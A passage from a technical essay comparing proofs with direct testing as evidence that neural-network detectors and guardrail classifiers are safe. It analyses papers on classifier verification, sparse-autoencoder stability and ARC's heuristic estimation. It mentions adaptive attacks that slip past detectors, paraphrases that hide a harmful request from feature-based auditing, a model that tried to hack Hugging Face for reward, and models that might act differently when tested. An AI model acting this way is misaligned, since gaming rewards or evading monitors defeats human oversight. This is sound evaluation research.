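These figures depend on the transport assumption, which requires that in deployment the agent's chance of passing a step never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this, and a limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose every attempt succeeds in one campaign out of ten, and every attempt fails in the other nine. Each step then has an average success rate of 10%. If the attempts were independent, an agent would pass two steps in two attempts 1% of the time, but here it does so 10% of the time. Attacks on a detector could easily behave like this, because a wording that gets past it once will probably do so again.

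Engineers can test with attackers, but they have to count whole campaigns. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. If 20 independent campaigns fail, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate at 95% confidence, and only for that kind of campaign. A failed campaign is also weak evidence unless the same method is known to succeed against a vulnerable model. On one model, the defence of Tran and colleagues stopped the standard attacks but often failed against an attack that adapted to it.

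### Direct testing gives a bound at least as tight

Engineers need labelled images of right bends to measure the detector's miss rate. But they could also run the whole network on those images and count how often it steers strongly left. This direct test needs neither a detector nor a proof.

If the proof holds, direct testing on the same sample can never give a worse bound. By the reasoning behind the end-to-end bound, the number of failures in the sample is at most the number of images that are misses or lie outside S. Fewer events in a sample of the same size give a lower upper bound. For 3,000 labelled right bends, the bounds on the rate of unsafe outputs are:

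| Result on 3,000 right bends | Bound from the detector, region and proof | Bound from direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| No misses, none outside S | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 6 misses, no unsafe outputs | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| 6 misses, 2 unsafe outputs | 0.39% | 0.21% |
| 30 misses or outside S, no unsafe outputs | 1.4% | 0.10% |

The two-part bound is at best as tight as the bound from direct testing, and it can be much looser when the region is small. Of the 100 held-out harmful prompts, 77 fell outside the box that Kezins and colleagues drew, so a two-part bound on the error rate from those prompts must be above 77%, however well the classifier did on them. Direct testing also doesn't require trusting the verifier, and it runs the network as deployed, including rounding.

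Direct testing needs no more labels than testing that relies on the proof, and probably far fewer. A failure requires an unsafe output, so engineers who test the network directly on a large unlabelled collection need to label only the images on which it steers strongly left. If the proof holds, the network never steers strongly left on an image that the detector accepts inside S, so engineers could use the proof to skip those images and label the rest. But the rest would include every image that direct testing requires them to label.

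Software reliability engineers rank the methods in a similar way. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) describes testing the whole system as the standard approach and offers a method based on component tests for when that is impractical. For each set of components whose joint failure would bring down the system, the method adds up the failure-free tests on those components. The smallest such total, N_min, gives an upper bound on the failure probability of about 3/N_min at 95% confidence. In the paper's five-component example, the best way to divide 20,000 tests gives an N_min of 8,000 and a bound of 0.037%, whereas 20,000 failure-free tests on the whole system would give 0.015%. In a two-part guarantee, a proof about the head removes the need to test the head separately, so all the tests can go to the detector and the region.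 The resulting bound matches the one from direct testing but does not improve on it.

Combining a proof with tests can give a stronger guarantee than testing alone on the same computing budget, when running the system uses most of that budget. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, studied an automatic braking system that takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The researchers proved that when both are accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. They then ran all their simulations in the other conditions and got a stronger guarantee than from testing the whole system with the same computing budget. If a proof covers 90% of conditions, n simulations of the remaining 10%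 without a failure bound the overall failure rate at 0.3/n, instead of 3/n without the proof.

The saving depends on features that the Audi case lacks. A written model of the environment specifies the weather and the width of the car ahead in every simulation, so nobody needs a learned detector to recognise them, and their frequencies are known. Each simulation also takes much more computation than running a network once. In the Audi case, computing a steering suggestion from an image takes one run of the network, and engineers have to do most of that run anyway to get the activation.

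### Where the proof still helps

A proof is useful when testers cannot safely let the system produce its output. Computing a steering angle from recorded images is harmless, but an AI agent with access to real computers can do damage during a test. *returning to arc* (2026), by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to get reward. With a proof about the head, testers could run only the encoder and record the activations, so the head would never choose an action. Testers can often use a sandbox instead, though, and no verifier can yet handle the head of a capable agent unless the cut between encoder and head comes very late in the network.

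One detector can also serve many heads or many properties. Suppose a company wants to check 1,000 rules about what the network must not do on a right bend. Direct testing gives a separate count for each rule, and to have 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, the company has to use 9.9/n instead of 3/n. With 3,000 images, each bound is then 0.33% instead of 0.10%. With proofs for all 1,000 rules over the same region, every failure of any rule is one of the same misses or departures from S, so one bound of 0.10% covers them all.

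The advantage grows if engineers keep changing the head after seeing test results. The test images then gradually become training data, and a clean result is weaker evidence each time. The detector's sample stays valid as long as the encoder is fixed, because changing the head does not change which images the detector misses. Vin and colleagues similarly point out that, when a system is verified in parts, only the parts that change need new evidence. The benefit disappears if engineers retrain the whole network, since that changes the encoder too.

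A proof can also help when the mix of inputs changes but the detector stays equally reliable. Suppose that 0.1% of right bends are sharp where the test sample is collected, and that the head fails on every sharp one. A sample of 3,000 right bends would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. If the car moves to mountain roads where half of the right bends are sharp, the head will fail on half of the right bends. A proof over a region that contains the activations of sharp bends rules out these failures for every sharp bend that the detector accepts.

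But the same 3,000 images are equally weak evidence that the detector recognises sharp bends. Engineers would need another reason to trust it there, such as a separate sample of sharp bends, which they could also use to test the head directly. The benefit is therefore limited to cases where they have good reason to trust the detector when conditions change and less reason to trust the head. Darkness would not be such a case, because it affects the encoder that both depend on.

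Finally, only a proof can show that a failure never happens inside the region. If one right bend in 10 million produces an activation in S that the detector accepts and the head handles wrongly, testers would need about 30 million right bends to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ruling out such a rare failure barely changes a bound on the average failure rate, because a bound of 0.1% on misses is 10,000 times larger than this failure's rate. It matters more against an attacker, who could otherwise search for an activation that causes the failure.

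In programming, a formal specification can define exactly what a program must do without being learned from examples, so a proof can cover the requirement itself. *SWE-Proof* (2026) studied AI agents that repair real software, where a repair can pass every hidden test and still behave differently from the correct one on inputs that no test covers. When agents wrote a formal specification and proved their code against it, their success rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points under a stricter check of correctness, compared with 27 points when they used a structured specification in ordinary language. In a two-part guarantee, the specification contains a learned detector, and the proof does not correct the detector's errors.

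### Exhaustive proofs, heuristic explanations and sampling

Researchers disagree about whether proof is the right goal. Some advocates of formal methods argue that only an exhaustive proof can support a claim that something is impossible, because every sample leaves some inputs untested. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call standard testing fundamentally insufficient where errors are intolerable. More careful advocates do not expect to prove that a large language model will never produce harmful text. They compare the model to a web browser, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely but not that the whole program never crashes.

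This argument is right that no number of tests could establish what the proof establishes inside the region. But the combined guarantee about real roads is still a claim about a rate, and direct testing supports the same kind of claim with less work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, also wants to go beyond sampling but thinks proof is too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, even incidental ones, and the resulting error terms make the bound loose. For example, if a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that does the same, proving anything about the later neuron would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this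 account, since their bound without sampling was far looser than their sampled one.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate on the assumption that parts of a computation are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a relationship. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. Finding more structure may change the estimate, but it can't invalidate a correct proof.

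ARC wants to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a single catastrophe by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

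ARC also objects to an assumption behind sampling. If a model gives the same answer on 100 test inputs, a tester infers that it does so on most others. An ARC researcher argued in 2026 that this kind of inference is acceptable when studying nature but unsafe for a trained model, because training has shaped the model to look good to its developers and may have shaped it to fool them. On this view, a sample can show how often users ask for something harmful, but it is poor evidence of what the model will do in untested situations.

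That objection also applies to the concept link. The detector reads the model's activations, and a model that can distinguish tests from deployment might produce different activations during tests. The activations from 3,000 test inputs would then not be a representative sample of those in deployment, so the rule of three would not apply. A proof about the head does not solve this problem, because it takes the encoder's activations as given.

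ARC's method is at an early stage and does not yet work on trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of the average output of networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, made without running the networks. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. ARC's executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Reaching them would make it possible to predict when a model will start to fail on new kinds of input, which neither proofs about a head nor samples can do.

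A heuristic estimate still needs a definition of the event it estimates. ARC defines the event with a "catastrophe detector", for example a group of language models that examine each output, and acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC's approach would therefore replace the proof or the sample, but it would still need evidence that the detector tracks catastrophes.

Sampling methods have become more rigorous, but this need remains. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Sampling responses gives an upper bound, which is loose when the sample is small. In one experiment with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the upper bound was about 26%, roughly what a dozen harmless responses would support.

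They also compute a lower bound that is certain to be correct. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its responses form a tree, and the probability of any response is the product of the probabilities along its path. They search the tree for harmful responses, guided by a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless responses, and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability because the search can only leave harmful responses out. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid, which makes this a useful way to use an unreliable detector. The lower bounds were tiny, mostly between 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶, but they showed that harmful responses were possible where sampling had found none.

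"Harmful" here means whatever a separate judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and most of the experiments used short word lists. In one experiment, the prompt asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The model warned that this was illegal and then named Scapy, a general tool for working with network data, and the response counted as harmful because Scapy was on the list. The lower bound holds exactly for how often the model uses the listed words. A classifier would probably judge such responses better, but engineers would have to measure its errors on labelled responses before the bound could support a claim about harm.

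## A worked case: harm classifiers built on language models

Companies that run chatbots often add a second model that scores each message for harm and blocks those that score too high. Kezins and colleagues call such a model a guardrail classifier. In May 2026 they tried to prove that three of these classifiers block everything in a region of harmful activations, and they describe this as the first formal analysis of its kind. The head of each classifier is a single weighted sum, so they could use a short formula instead of the verifier. The whole project took about four hours of GPU time.

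The region also serves as the detector. The proved property would be that every activation in the region scores above the blocking threshold. The concept link would be that every harmful message produces an activation in the region.

### The classifiers and the harmful records

Kezins and colleagues built the classifiers from BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, and from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all three on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of 34,248 prompts and chatbot exchanges. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports at least three annotations per item, about 74% agreement between annotators, and labels for risks as different as weapons, self-harm, privacy and hate.

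The regions come from another dataset, ToxiGen, which contains only statements about 13 minority groups. Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 of its records labelled "toxic" and 100 labelled "benign". They acknowledge that a region built this way gives no guarantee about other kinds of harm, such as privacy violations, although the training data covered several of them.

The ToxiGen labels need some care because they depend on the prompt, whatever the generated sentence says. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, gave the language model GPT-3 five sentences about a group and had it write a sixth, which they labeled "toxic" if the five were hateful. People who rated 8,960 of the generated sentences judged only 58–67% of those labeled toxic to be toxic, depending on how the researchers had steered GPT-3. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, re-annotated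 data from ToxiGen and four other datasets and found ToxiGen's toxicity labels "particularly noisy".

Most of the 10,000 records may still be harmful, because the classifiers probably take all six sentences as input, not just the sixth. The sample records printed by Kezins and colleagues include all six. Their Llama classifier also flagged all 100 harmful records in a test, which would be surprising if a third of them contained nothing hateful. One of the printed records is hateful as a whole because it opens with a list of insults about women, although it ends with a harmless remark by GPT-3 about news articles from Philadelphia.

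If the classifiers read all six sentences, the 10,000 records are much less varied than 10,000 separate texts would be. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected only 20 to 50 example sentences for each group and label, so a few hundred hateful sentences, in different combinations, would make up most of the text. A held-out record would resemble the records inside the region far more than a real user's message would.

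### Checking a box by its worst corner

Each classifier takes the activation of one token, which summarises the whole message, and computes

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

Here z₁ to z_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are learned weights and b is a learned constant. The result s is the logit, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns into a score between 0 and 1. Since the sigmoid always rises with s, the score is above the threshold τ exactly when the logit is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5.

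Now let the region be a box, where each zᵢ can take any value between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The limits on one neuron do not depend on the other neurons, so each term wᵢzᵢ can be minimised separately. The term is smallest at lᵢ if wᵢ is zero or positive, and at uᵢ if wᵢ is negative. Together, these choices give a corner of the box where the logit is lowest. If the logit at that corner is above the threshold, it is above the threshold everywhere in the box and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise the corner is a counterexample and the answer is SAT. The check takes about one multiplication per neuron and never returns "unknown".

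A small example shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose the activation has two neurons, the logit is 2z₁ − z₂ − 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Three harmful records have these activations:

| Activation (z₁, z₂) | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

The classifier classifies all three records correctly. In the smallest box around them, z₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and z₂ from 0 to 2. The weight on z₁ is positive and the weight on z₂ is negative, so the worst corner is (1, 2). The logit there is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the score is 0.27, so the answer is SAT. However, no record lies near that corner.

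The three records lie on a straight line, so a box rotated to align with it shrinks to the segment between (1, 0) and (3, 2). The lowest logit on the segment is 1, so the answer becomes UNSAT. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes this way, a method they take from Casadio and colleagues' work on sentence embeddings. The rotation adds no error because they also apply it to the weights, which leaves every logit unchanged.

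### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues tested each of the three classifiers at two thresholds, using a single box around all 10,000 harmful records and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. The result was SAT for every box. The researchers conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that testing with attacks cannot substitute for verification.

For the single box, nobody needed the formula to get this answer. The worst corner scores no higher than any record in the box, so one harmful record below the threshold guarantees SAT. There was at least one for each classifier:

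| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Zero-miss threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |

(The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between catching harmful records and sparing benign ones. The zero-miss threshold is the lowest score that any of 100 harmful test records received.)

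Kezins and colleagues found these low scores while looking for the cause of the SAT answers, and they treat the scores as confirmation that the answers are not artefacts of the boxes' shape. The low scores do show that the classifiers make mistakes, but they came from running the classifiers on the records, which is ordinary testing. That testing found actual messages that the classifiers miss. The corner of a box is only a list of numbers, and Kezins and colleagues say they cannot turn it back into text.

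The boxes would very probably have failed even if every record had scored well. Suppose the d rotated coordinates vary independently, follow bell curves and affect the logit equally. The lowest of 10,000 values on one coordinate is then nearly 4 standard deviations below the mean. The box's worst corner combines such an extreme on every coordinate, so its logit is nearly 4√d standard deviations below the average logit. That is more than 100 standard deviations for an activation with 768 numbers and about 250 for one with 4,096, whereas the lowest logit of any actual record would be about 4 below. Real activations do not fit these assumptions exactly, but the gap is so large that we learn very little about the classifier from a SAT result on a box like this.

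With several smaller boxes, it is less clear whether the SAT answers come from the low-scoring records or from empty corners. The clustering method can leave isolated records out of every cluster, so the low-scoring records may not be in any of the boxes.

### Why Llama's box left out most harmful records

An UNSAT answer would not have been very useful for Llama either, since its single box captured only 23 of the 100 held-out harmful records. Using several boxes raised that number to at most 28.

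GPT-2's single box did much better, containing 83 of the 100 harmful records, but it also contained 44 of the 100 benign ones. Kezins and colleagues report this as 56% precision, defining precision as the share of benign records outside the box. (Under the usual definition, it would be 65%.) An UNSAT answer for that box would have proved that the classifier blocks all 44 benign records. Splitting the box into smaller ones raised the precision, as Kezins and colleagues define it, to about 65% but cut the number of harmful records inside to about 61.

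Kezins and colleagues think Llama's figure is low because the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a vast and dispersed area. The number of coordinates explains much of the low figure without that assumption, since a record falls outside the box if it is out of range on any one of them. If the coordinates vary independently, a new record falls inside a box drawn around 9,900 earlier ones about 86% of the time for 768 coordinates, the size of a GPT-2 small activation, and about 44% of the time for Llama's 4,096. The measured figures were 83% and 23%. The rotation may account for some of Llama's remaining shortfall, because the same 9,900 records determined the angle of the box, so it fits them more closely than it fits new records.

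Results from control engineering support the same conclusion. In *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, Devonport and Arcak estimate which states a machine can reach by drawing the smallest box around simulated examples. They give a formula for how many examples guarantee that the box contains a given share of new ones. With 9,900 examples, fixed axes and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees that at most about 25% of new examples fall outside the box when there are 768 coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 5% for 4,096 coordinates would take about 260,000 examples, nearly twice the number of toxic statements in ToxiGen. Fitting the box's rotation to the data as well would require many more.

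A tighter shape around the same records would not help. Their convex hull, the tightest convex shape that contains them, lies inside the box, so it cannot capture any new record that the box misses. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* collects theoretical results on how rarely a new point falls inside the hull of earlier ones in high dimensions. Kezins and colleagues suggest that tighter non-convex shapes could improve coverage, but such a shape would have to extend beyond the box to include any of the 77 records that the box left out.

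The remaining option is to test the box on fresh records, which *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) calls the holdout method. Since 77 of 100 records fell outside the box, the true share outside is at most about 84%, with 95% confidence. Strictly, this bound applies to the box built from 9,900 records. Kezins and colleagues used all 10,000 for the final proofs, which left no harmful records for testing the final box, though 1% more data is unlikely to have changed it much.

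### Gaussian certificates

Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer kind of region. They described the activations of the harmful records with one or three Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre and a spread in every direction. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so each cloud gives a bell curve of logits. If the curve has mean m and standard deviation v, and the threshold corresponds to a logit of t, the share of the curve above the threshold is

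Φ((m − t)/v)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With three clouds, the certificate is the average of the three shares, weighted by the size of each cloud.

This calculation is exact, but it is a statement about the fitted curve. It equals the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches only if real harmful messages follow that curve. The share caught is also easy to measure directly, and the two can be compared. In this table, the last two columns follow from the accuracy and recall that Kezins and colleagues report for 100 harmful and 100 benign records:

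| Classifier and threshold | Gaussian certificate | Harmful records caught, of 100 | Benign records flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, balanced | 0.90 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, zero-miss | 0.98 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama, both | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, balanced | 0.55 | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, zero-miss | 1.00 | 100 | 59 |

For GPT-2 at the balanced threshold, the difference between 0.90 and 85 of 100 is within sampling error. The differences for Llama and BERT are far too large for sampling error to explain. If 20% of harmful records scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that 100 random ones would all score above it is about 2 in 10 billion. BERT's gap is about as unlikely to arise by chance. Either the Gaussians fit badly or the 100 test records are not a fair sample of the 10,000.

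For BERT, a bad fit could easily be the explanation. Kezins and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, so the certificate depends only on the mean and spread of the logits. A certificate of 0.55 puts the mean about 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. With that mean and spread, the share of logits above the threshold could be anything from about 2% to 100%. For example, if 86% of the logits were about half a standard deviation above the threshold and the other 14% were about 2.35 standard deviations below it, the classifier would catch 86% of the records, but the certificate would still be about 0.55.

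Llama's certificate has a different weakness, which is that it treats the neurons within each cloud as independent. Kezins and colleagues assumed this because a full description of how 4,096 neurons vary together takes more than 8 million numbers, far too many to estimate from 10,000 records. For example, if two neurons with weights 1 and −1 each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the mean logit is 1 above the threshold, the neurons mostly cancel each other's variation and the classifier catches 99% of the records. The formula gives 76% because it ignores the correlation. If both weights are 1 instead, the classifier catches 70%, but the formula still gives 76%. A certificate that assumes independence can therefore be too low or too high.

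The certificates also rank GPT-2 first at the balanced thresholds, although it is the worst of the three at telling harmful records from benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. The certificate ignores false alarms. GPT-2 scores 0.98 at the zero-miss threshold while flagging 83 of 100 benign records, and a classifier that flagged every record would score a perfect 1.00.

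Counting how many of the 10,000 harmful records score above each threshold would settle most of these questions without assuming a shape for the distribution. Kezins and colleagues had the scores, since they report the lowest one for each classifier. A fitted curve could in principle give information about failures too rare to appear in the sample, but those lie in the tail of the curve, where there are the fewest records to check the fit.

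### The zero-miss threshold

Kezins and colleagues describe the zero-miss threshold as a guarantee of perfect recall on the records they tested, which is true by construction. The threshold did not give perfect recall on the larger set. For all three classifiers, the lowest of the 10,000 scores was below the threshold, and for Llama it was 0.003 against a threshold of 0.80.

This is unsurprising. If the 100 test records are a random sample of the 10,000, there is only a 1% chance that they include the lowest-scoring record. On average, about 1% of the remaining 9,900 records, or roughly 100, will score below the threshold. The 3/n bound from the previous section allows for up to about 3%. The threshold therefore supports the useful claim that the classifier misses at most about 3% of records like these, but not that it misses none. At this threshold, BERT also flags 59 of 100 benign records.

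### What a proof about this head can cover

Better regions would not have changed the outcome much, because Kezins and colleagues cut the network at a point where the remaining head computes only one weighted sum. For such a head, the largest region for which the answer is UNSAT is the set of all activations that score above the threshold. The property holds there by definition, and any other region that earns an UNSAT must lie inside it. A message's activations fall in this set exactly when the classifier blocks the message. The share of harmful messages that the set covers is therefore the share that the classifier catches, which engineers can only find out by testing.

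So a successful proof about such a head cannot cover more harmful messages than the classifier catches, and a proof over a box covers fewer. Llama's classifier caught all 100 held-out harmful records, which bounds its miss rate on similar records at about 3%. An UNSAT answer for its box would have covered only 23 of those 100.

The encoder remains in doubt, and Kezins and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee about it. It has about 8 billion learned numbers, compared with 4,097 in the Llama head, and it determines whether a harmful message ends up on the correct side of the threshold. An attacker who rewords a message is trying to change the activation the encoder produces, and the head will score the new activation exactly as the formula predicts.

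## Reducing what must be assumed: proofs about features and checks in use

Tests show how often a reworded request escapes the detector, but only for the wordings somebody tried. Researchers can depend less on such tests by proving limits on how far a detector's reading changes when the wording changes, or by checking a proof's assumptions while the system is running.

### Sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for a model

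A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor detector for any of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activation at one layer. For an activation z it computes

f = ReLU(Wz + b) and ẑ = Vf + c

Training sets the weights W and V and the constants b and c so that ẑ is close to z while most of the numbers in f are zero. Each number in f is a feature. Ladner and Althoff worked mainly with autoencoders for GPT-2, which turn an activation of 768 numbers into 24,576 features. At layer 6, about 74 features are active (above zero) for a typical input. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "mold growth and health implications". An auditor can then read the labels of the strongest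 features as a summary of what the model is processing, and an engineer can use a single feature as a detector.

The summary describes the autoencoder, which only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore measure how large the error can get over a set of activations, including ones that an attacker might cause. Let r be the largest error that an auditor would accept. The autoencoder passes the test for a set of activations if, for every z in the set, each number in ẑ is within r of the corresponding number in z. They call this property δ-equivalence, writing δ for r. They apply a similar test to transcoders, which reproduce the output of an MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately).

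A small reconstruction error does not make the features stable. Suppose the activation is a single number z, the features are f₁ = ReLU(z − 0.1) and f₂ = ReLU(−z − 0.1), and the reconstruction is ẑ = f₁ − f₂. The error is never more than 0.1, but if a new wording moves z from 0.15 to −0.15, f₁ switches off and f₂ switches on, and the auditor reads a different label. Stable features are not enough either. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an autoencoder that keeps the same harmless features active for every input, so its features reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore measure both the error and the stability.

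How much r matters depends on what engineers do with the features. A feature used as a detector is a function of the activation, like any other probe, so the bound γ + δ holds however badly the autoencoder reproduces z. The error matters when engineers prove something about ẑ and want it to hold for z. In the earlier steering example, the head computes z₁ − 2z₂, and the proof showed that this value never falls below −0.5 in the region when the detector accepts. If that proof were about reproduced activations, the real activation could differ by up to r in each number, and the steering value by up to 3r. The real value would then be guaranteed to stay above the unsafe limit of −1 only if r were less than 1/6.

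### How large an error the verifier allows

To get the sets of activations, Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from a standard text collection and picked a word with many meanings from each sentence. They paraphrased each sentence by replacing words before the chosen one with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, or by having a language model rewrite it. They ran every paraphrase through the model and recorded the activations at the chosen word. For each sentence, they drew a box around the activations at each layer.

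The verifier works on a combined network that passes the activation both through the autoencoder and around it, then outputs the difference. It tries to prove that this difference stays within r over the whole box. If it succeeds, the researchers try a smaller r, and if it fails or runs out of time, they try a larger one. An attack that searches the box for an activation with a large error gives a lower bound on the worst error, and the smallest proven r gives an upper bound.

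This check takes little compute even though the autoencoder is wide, because the autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer and, over a box, the verifier can calculate the exact range of each feature before the ReLU. It then replaces each ReLU with a straight line plus an allowance for error, and multiplies everything out into a single 768-by-768 matrix. A check took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. The method also worked for an autoencoder with 131,072 features, built for Llama 3.2 1B.

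At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove that the error was below 1, but paraphrasing changed the model's own activations by about as much. The error grew in later layers, so much that Ladner and Althoff think it arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The errors that the attack found also grew, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase. The other models showed the same trend. For Llama 3.2 1B at layer 1, the median worst error was between 0.06 and 0.23 when one word changed, and between 0.19 and 1.9 when a language model rewrote the sentence.

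Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, using the verifier's bound propagation to estimate the set of all possible errors over a box and penalising the size of that set. This cut the verified error by about 90%. It also reduced the number of active features per input from 74 to 14, which makes the features easier to read. The retrained autoencoder reproduced unaltered sentences slightly less well.

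Retraining greatly reduced the bound on the reproduction error, but the bound is still large. Its median after retraining was about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. In the median test sentence, paraphrasing moved no number in the activation by more than about 0.7 from the centre of its box, so the theorem allows an error in the reproduction about 70 times as large as the change from paraphrasing. The real error may be much smaller, but a proof about the reproduced activation would have to allow for the proved bound. For very small boxes, with a half-width of 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

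### Which features survive a paraphrase

For stability, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features of a sentence with the 20 strongest after an attack. Their score divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. If 14 of the 20 features survive, the score is 14/26, or 0.54, and if 5 survive it is 5/35, or 0.14. The table gives the average score over all layers for the autoencoders of five model families:

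| Model | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In GPT-2's worst layer, rewriting sentences reduced the score to 0.05, or about 2 features out of 20. Transcoders were no safer in general. GPT-2's transcoder did much better than its autoencoder, but the Gemma and Llama transcoders did worse on rewritten sentences.

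The attack could choose any activation in the box, and most points in a box probably match no sentence, so real paraphrases may keep more features than the table suggests. The paper's main example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features for this request had labels from biology. Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the activations of versions with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found an activation inside it at which all four had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features would have let the request through. But that activation may not match any real sentence, so the example does not establish that typing "somebody" is enough to hide the request.

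The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff calculate the lowest and highest value of every feature over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. On the layer 6 autoencoder of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after retraining. The true number that stay may be higher, since the test assumes that all the competing features can reach their highest values at once, which may be impossible for any single activation.

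Ladner and Althoff think the model is probably the cause, because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. If the model treats a sentence and its paraphrase differently, an accurate reading of the model should change too. This argument supports the autoencoder as a description of the model, but it does not help an engineer who needs to recognise a harmful request in any wording.

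A stronger proof could let one labelled example replace many. If it showed that the "harmful" feature stays above its threshold throughout the box around a harmful request, the detector would catch every paraphrase whose activation lies in that box. Engineers would then need test samples only to show that the boxes cover the requests people send. Such a proof may be achievable for some features, because staying above a threshold is an easier condition than staying in the top 20.

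### What the theorems leave to evidence

No theorem shows that a feature's label is accurate. The eight strongest features for the request about culturing a sample included ones labelled "copyright / licensing" and "cultural practices". A proof that the "copyright / licensing" feature stays active would give no information about copyright. Ladner and Althoff also cite findings that autoencoders trained on models with random weights get labels that score about as well as those for trained models, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. An autoencoder may also lack a feature for a particular danger, in which case it can pass every test and still never detect that danger.

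The boxes are also empirical, because each one encloses the activations of sampled paraphrases at one layer. A wording that nobody sampled can produce an activation outside the box. A stricter method would start from a set that contains every combination of synonyms and compute how that set spreads through the layers. Ladner and Althoff found that the computed sets often become too wide to be useful.

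They propose to verify the model one block (an attention layer and the MLP after it) at a time. The verifier would compute a box containing every possible output of a block and check that it fits inside the next block's input box. If every box fitted, no combination of synonyms could produce an activation outside the boxes, so δ would be zero for the starting set. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they used are about five times too small for this. Even if the method worked, the starting set would contain only synonym swaps for one sentence, and a synonym may belong to a different sense of the word.

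### Proofs about circuits

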